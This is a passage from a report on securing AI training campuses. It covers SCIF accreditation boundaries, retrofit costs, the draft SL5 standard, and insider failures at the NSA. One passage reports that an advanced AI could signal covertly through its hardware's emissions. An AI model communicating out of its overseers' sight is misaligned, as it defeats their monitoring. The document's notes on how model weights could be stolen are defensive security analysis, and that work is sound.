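A month's delay during construction costs much less than a month's delay at the end, provided the developer can postpone delivery of the chips or send them to another site. A company with many data centers, like Amazon, could do this more easily than one with a single campus. Opening a campus in stages also limits the cost of delay. Oracle delivered Abilene's buildings to OpenAI in groups over more than a year. If only the first group had to wait for approval while officials reviewed the others during construction, most of the chips would not sit idle.

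A developer that decides to secure a campus after building it is in the worst position, because it may have to open finished walls. Holland & Knight (2025) warned landlords that retrofitting an existing SCIF to newer standards might cost more than a complete rebuild, though that advice concerned leased space in older buildings. On an AI campus, the substations, generators and most of the cooling could stay, so a retrofit should cost less than the $9.9 billion that Epoch AI's model estimates for all of Abilene's construction.

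The developer could avoid most of the idle time by running ordinary commercial work until the retrofit begins, then closing one building at a time. If each of Abilene's eight buildings closed for six months, the idle chips would lose about $390 million per building, or $3.1 billion in all. The work would take four years, and the chips in the first building would be at least five years old when the last one reopened, unless Oracle had replaced them.

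## Where an accredited boundary could be drawn on an AI training campus

An accredited boundary could enclose individual racks, one hall, one building or every building on the campus. A wider boundary leaves room for a larger training run but brings more technicians, cables and pipes under the rules. None of these spaces can become a SCIF without a government sponsor and SCI to protect, and a company's model weights are not normally classified.

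### Racks, halls, buildings and the whole campus

The table describes a campus roughly like Stargate Abilene, with eight buildings of 100 megawatts each and four 25-megawatt halls per building. The last column estimates how long a training run of 10^27 calculations, ten times the earlier example, would take at El Capitan's speed per megawatt. More efficient chips would shorten all the times by the same factor.

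| Boundary | What lies inside | Traffic that crosses it | Power and cooling equipment | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rack | Accelerators and their processors | Everything sent between racks | All outside | Depends on how many racks work together |
| One hall (25 MW) | 250 racks, with their switches and storage | Data for other halls and offices | Mostly outside, shared with other halls | 2.6 years |
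| One building (100 MW) | Four halls, electrical rooms, pumps and offices | Data for other buildings and offices | Mostly inside, apart from the substation and outdoor units | 8 months |
| Whole campus (800 MW) | Eight buildings and the ground between them | Data for offices and other sites | Inside the fence, apart from the grid connection | 1 month |

An accrediting official is unlikely to approve a rack on its own, because a SCIF's perimeter consists of walls, a floor and a ceiling. Enclosed racks would work better as an extra layer inside an accredited hall. Used alone, they would leave the cables between racks exposed, and during training those cables constantly carry data that a thief might use to reconstruct parts of the model. The storage racks would also need protection. A training run regularly saves "checkpoints" so that it can restart after a fault, and the Foundation for American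 Innovation points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

A hall is the smallest space that fits the SCIF rules well, but utilities shared with the rest of the building complicate accreditation. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specification, pipes and cables that serve other areas may not pass through a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves a way to reduce the risk. A water main that crosses the accredited hall to reach the next one therefore needs approval or a new route. The center also says that electrical utilities should enter at a single point. Data centers often bring in two feeds by separate routes so that one accident can't cut both. The designer would have to give up some of that separation or persuade the official to accept two entrances.

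The accredited hall can still share a cooling plant with its neighbors. A heat exchanger at the boundary would let heat out while keeping the hall's water in a separate loop. Technicians could then repair the main pumps without entering the SCIF. But anyone who controlled the shared plant could overheat the hall and stop the training run. Sharing power creates a similar risk of sabotage, and a spy on the same circuit might learn something from changes in the current.

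Accrediting the whole building removes most of these problems, because its pipes and cables no longer serve anyone outside the SCIF. It also makes expansion easier. Two neighboring halls in one SCIF can each be a compartmented area with its own access control, whereas any door between two separate SCIFs must be bolted and alarmed on both sides. Where the SCIF already has open storage, a compartmented area needs only a controlled door, and the specification forbids separate alarms for it. However, accrediting the whole building means that everyone who services its pumps and switchgear needs approval or an escort.

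A campus has no continuous walls and roof, so it probably can't be one SCIF. The owner would instead have each building accredited and use the fence and guards as security in depth. The main advantage over accrediting a single building is more computing power, and the main difficulty is connecting the buildings.

Suppose two buildings train one model with a trillion weights and exchange a full set of updates, at two bytes per weight, in ten seconds. That takes 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. If one encryption device handles 100 gigabits per second, the link needs 16 of them at each end. A SCIF can instead send unencrypted data through a protected distribution system, a hardened or alarmed conduit that makes the cable difficult to reach. Conduits are practical between buildings on land that the developer controls, but much less so between campuses, where the data may travel over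 public networks. NIST lists interception on such networks as a threat to training across several data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

One building is probably the smallest useful boundary for frontier training. A single hall could hold a government customer's copy of a model or be used for fine-tuning, but a large training run would take too long there.

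### New buildings and conversions

A developer can choose the boundary much more freely before anyone has designed the building. *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a set of slides from the Society of American Military Engineers, puts the risk assessment, security plan, checklists and concept approval before the request for proposals. An AI developer that hires its builder first and looks for a sponsor later reverses this order. Adamo Security calls going ahead without an accrediting official's approval "build on risk". A later sponsor would probably have to treat the finished building as a conversion, even if it followed the technical specification exactly.

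In a new building, designers can route shared pipes around the first accredited hall and put the electrical rooms where technicians can reach them without entering it. The specification permits spare conduits through the perimeter for future utilities if the builder fills them with soundproofing material and caps them. A developer could therefore accredit one hall now and connect more equipment later without cutting new holes in its walls.

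The walls may be the easier part of a conversion because existing brick or concrete can often stay. Outside the United States, when a SCIF expands into space that was not already controlled at the Secret level, builders must first carry out "maximum demolition" of that space. The specification's chapter on ordinary domestic construction has no such rule. A domestic official could accept a finished hall but might still want walls opened in case uncleared workers hid devices in them.

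Moving the utilities may be harder. Closing one Abilene building for six months would cost about $390 million in lost chip value, so closing one of four equal halls would cost about $98 million. But if the builders have to shut off water or power to the other three halls while they reroute the mains, the saving disappears. Converting the whole building avoids much of the rerouting but idles all its chips. Shielded racks are easiest to add to an existing site, because they can arrive with the next generation of chips, but they don't turn the room around them into a SCIF.

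### Why a company's model does not qualify

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it, and only if it belongs to one of the categories in the order. If a developer trains a model with its own money, data and computers, the weights normally don't meet the first condition, so they are a trade secret rather than classified information.

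Under ODNI's rules, the company also can't accredit its own building. NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command, summarized the military's position in training slides as "No Concept Approval = no requirement = no SCIF."

A contract might give an agency enough control over a model to classify it. That would solve the legal problem, but many developers would not want it because it would destroy much of the model's commercial value. The company probably couldn't sell public access to a classified model, and staff without clearances, including most foreign researchers, would have to stop working on it.

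### Contracts and tenants

A company can get a sponsor by winning a classified contract that requires a SCIF. For an AI developer, this might be a contract to train a model on intelligence reports. According to Adamo Security, the sponsor states the SCIF requirement in a form called a DD-254, and the government then assigns an accrediting official.

An accredited hall would do little to keep the developer's general model from foreign spies, because the developer would probably train that model outside the SCIF and send in a copy for further training on secret data. A thief who wanted the model's general abilities could steal the original. To protect it, the developer would have to train and store the original in accredited space too. ICD 705 does not specify whether a contractor may use a SCIF for its own commercial work, so permission would depend on the sponsor, and the staff who worked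 there would need clearances.

A developer could also rent a hall or building to an agency, which would bring its own SCI and sponsor its own accreditation. The developer's other buildings would benefit from any extra fencing and guards. The agency might also want a dedicated response force on site, which would count as security in depth. But the arrangement would give the developer little other protection, since the tenant's accreditation would not change the walls, staff checks or cables in the developer's own halls.

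Special access programs offer another way to find a sponsor. NAVFAC says that a facility for such a program does not need concept approval, because the program creates the requirement. Under the technical specification, an official can later review the facility's documents and accredit it as a SCIF if it met the standard without waivers. A secret military AI program could therefore start a building without concept approval, but a developer could not create such a program because it would have to be a government one. Broader federal action, such as the national security program that Nevo proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, might supply more sponsors.

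The classified cloud that CoreWeave and Leidos are planning would also depend on government customers. On July 30, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it "plans to offer" its cloud for training and running models in SCIF-accredited data centers. Leidos would help get the system's design accredited, run cyber operations and adapt the service to each customer's work.

CoreWeave's plan is conditional. The company described the services as "envisioned" and wrote that the government's needs and spending priorities would determine what the companies deploy. It did not name a site, a size or an opening date. The announcement doesn't make clear whether CoreWeave would build new SCIFs or put its equipment in existing ones. If the plan succeeds, it will be good evidence that a specialized AI cloud company can work under the SCIF rules, but weaker evidence about a whole campus, because agencies might buy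 only a few halls' worth of computing.

### The SL5 standard as a private version

A developer without a sponsor can still copy the rules. The most detailed attempt is the SL5 standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024. The standard is meant to stop an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a government's existing spying infrastructure. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the acknowledgments, contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

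The standard divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network connection to protected information must be in a Red Zone, and Black Zones have no such connection. The developer builds Red Zones to a subset of ICD 705. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the developer is guarding only against the theft of weights and encryption keys or also against sabotage, the theft of research ideas and misbehavior by the AI.

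The machines that handle the most important weights are in a "Weight Enclave", a more isolated area inside the Red Zone. Staff may not write and run code interactively there, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Most research happens in the less restricted part of the network, which must also be in Red Zones. A developer with researchers in San Francisco would therefore need a Red Zone in its office there as well as on the campus.

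The private version is stricter than the government's in several ways.

| | SCIF in the United States | SL5 Red Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Protected information | SCI | The developer's most capable models and related secrets |
| Who accredits it | A government official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Alarm response with open storage | 15 minutes with security in depth, otherwise 5 | 5 minutes |
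| Entry without an escort | People approved for the SCI | Staff at the highest of five company vetting levels, with two always present |
| Shielding | If the government's TEMPEST specialist requires it | Always, plus shielded racks for machines that use the weights |
| Protected conduit for data leaving the area | Only if the data is unencrypted | For all traffic from a Weight Enclave, even if encrypted |

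The two-person rule would affect the cost of running a site. Keeping one pair on duty in a building around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sick leave. An eight-building campus would need at least 68 staff to keep one pair in each building, and more if several repairs happened at once.

Shielding each rack as well as the room is partly a precaution against the model. Thiergart and colleagues write that an advanced AI could communicate secretly by varying the signals its hardware gives off. They have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels of attenuation or less.

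The rule that most affects the choice of boundary is that each Weight Enclave must be in a single physical facility. Separate enclaves may not connect directly over a network, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues do not clearly say whether a campus counts as one facility, but they require protected conduits for encrypted links between buildings, which suggests that an enclave can extend across several buildings. If it can't, the example campus would have eight separate 100-megawatt enclaves instead of one 800-megawatt enclave, and the 10^27 run would take eight months instead of one. The developer could divide the work differently, for instance by carrying updates between enclaves once a day, but the task force describes this as speculative.

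The other open questions include how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that serve more than one Red Zone, and whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks. Until the task force settles these points, two developers could follow the standard and build very different sites. The physical rules may also change. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Luis Cosio, one of the standard's authors, on "AI705", a set of changes to ICD 705 for AI data centers. An ODNI official gave opening remarks at the workshop, which shows some government interest but is not approval of AI705.

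Self-accreditation is the weakest part of the scheme, and the task force itself asks whether it provides meaningful assurance. The company that needs the building approved would also approve it. At Abilene's estimated cost, the company would lose about $65 million a month on an idle building, so a security officer who refused to sign would face great pressure. In the government's system, the officer who requests a waiver can't grant it, but the SL5 standard has no equivalent rule for company officers.

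The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because a defense SCIF's own site security manager often does the inspection. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* adds that government officials interpret ICD 705 differently from project to project. Still, a government official, unlike a developer, does not lose money when a campus opens late. A developer could get some of the same independence by giving an outside assessor the power to keep the building closed.

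Private vetting is also weaker, because a company can interview references and check public records but doesn't have an intelligence agency's files. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need government help to vet their staff adequately.

The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. To meet that target, a developer would almost certainly need to have the walls, conduits and shielding in place before making the decision.

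### Threats inside the boundary

Accreditation covers the building, and the usual security standards for the computers inside it have gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner, and concluded that the standards were not designed for such a facility. It still considers many of their controls essential and recommends adapting the standards rather than starting again.

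The gaps it found are mostly inside the perimeter, and accrediting the building would not reduce any of them. Security staff usually inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a data center, but most training traffic moves between accelerators, too fast for many monitoring tools. Small controllers on each server let administrators restart machines and replace firmware remotely, and an attacker who takes over the management network connecting them can spread across the whole cluster. Few companies make the key hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security.

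The cost of lost computing also complicates the response to an attack. Abilene loses about $17 million in value for each day it stands idle, so stopping a run to investigate a weak warning sign would cost much more than investigating an alarm on a SCIF door.

NIST has begun to fill some of the gaps with a draft published in July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft examines threats to the access, management, computing and storage systems of AI data centers. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, so it cannot replace a building standard. It is voluntary for private companies, though Wiley Rein expects that agencies may eventually write the final version into procurement contracts. The public comment period closed on September 25, 2026.

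Accredited buildings have also failed to stop insiders. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with legitimate access, took about 1.5 million files between August 2012 and May 2013, according to Packet Storm. A similar insider at an AI company might need to copy only one set of weights.

After Snowden's leak, the NSA adopted new safeguards, but auditors found that it had not carried out all of them. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Lacks Detailed Strategy to Implement Secure the Net Efforts* (2017) summarizes a declassified report by the Defense Department's inspector general. The NSA had completed four of seven measures, including two-person access to data centers and machine rooms, but it had not consistently secured its server racks or extended two-step login to all high-level administrators. The auditors found weaknesses at NSA sites in Utah and elsewhere. The article calls these sites "laboratories" and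 does not specify whether the Utah site is the Utah Data Center.

Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person access. The inspector general also found that staff were not properly scanning removable drives for viruses and that many security plans were inaccurate or incomplete. Either the earlier report had counted the two-person rule as complete when it was only partly working, or the agency had let it lapse.

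These findings concern daily practice, so they don't show that the NSA's walls or alarms were inadequate. The problems may also have been less serious than they sound. The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling* describes similar problems in a 2018 report and adds that the inspector general thought none of them serious enough to report immediately to the NSA's director or Congress. Still, the NSA struggled to keep racks locked and people in pairs, even though it had more experience with secrets than any AI company and a recent disaster to learn from. A developer should expect the same difficulty, especially on a campus with thousands of racks and frequent repairs.

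### What a stronger perimeter would still add

The argument for accreditation is that it makes physical theft and eavesdropping harder, even if it does little against hackers. Searches at the exits also make it somewhat harder for an insider to smuggle out a storage drive. Snowden's success shows that such measures can fail, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because failed thefts rarely become public.

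How much this helps depends on the other defenses. The next table is based on invented yearly chances of theft by each method, and on the assumptions that these chances are independent and that accreditation prevents 90% of physical thefts.

| | Remote hacking | Insider | Physical entry or eavesdropping | Total risk | Total with accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network and staff security | 10% | 5% | 2% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
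| Strong network and staff security | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Accreditation removes about a tenth of the risk if defenses elsewhere are weak, and nearly half if they are strong. With strong defenses, the actual benefit could be larger, because spies who can no longer get in over the network have more reason to target the building.

A developer with poor network security should therefore fix that first if it can make only one improvement. But physical security takes much longer to improve. Engineers can limit outgoing data or tighten server access after a building is finished, while adding thicker walls, shielding and protected conduits may require closing it. This is why the SL5 Task Force put the slowest measures in its first draft. A developer that expects to face the most capable spies in a few years has to decide on the physical boundary before it builds, even if hacking is the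 greater danger today.
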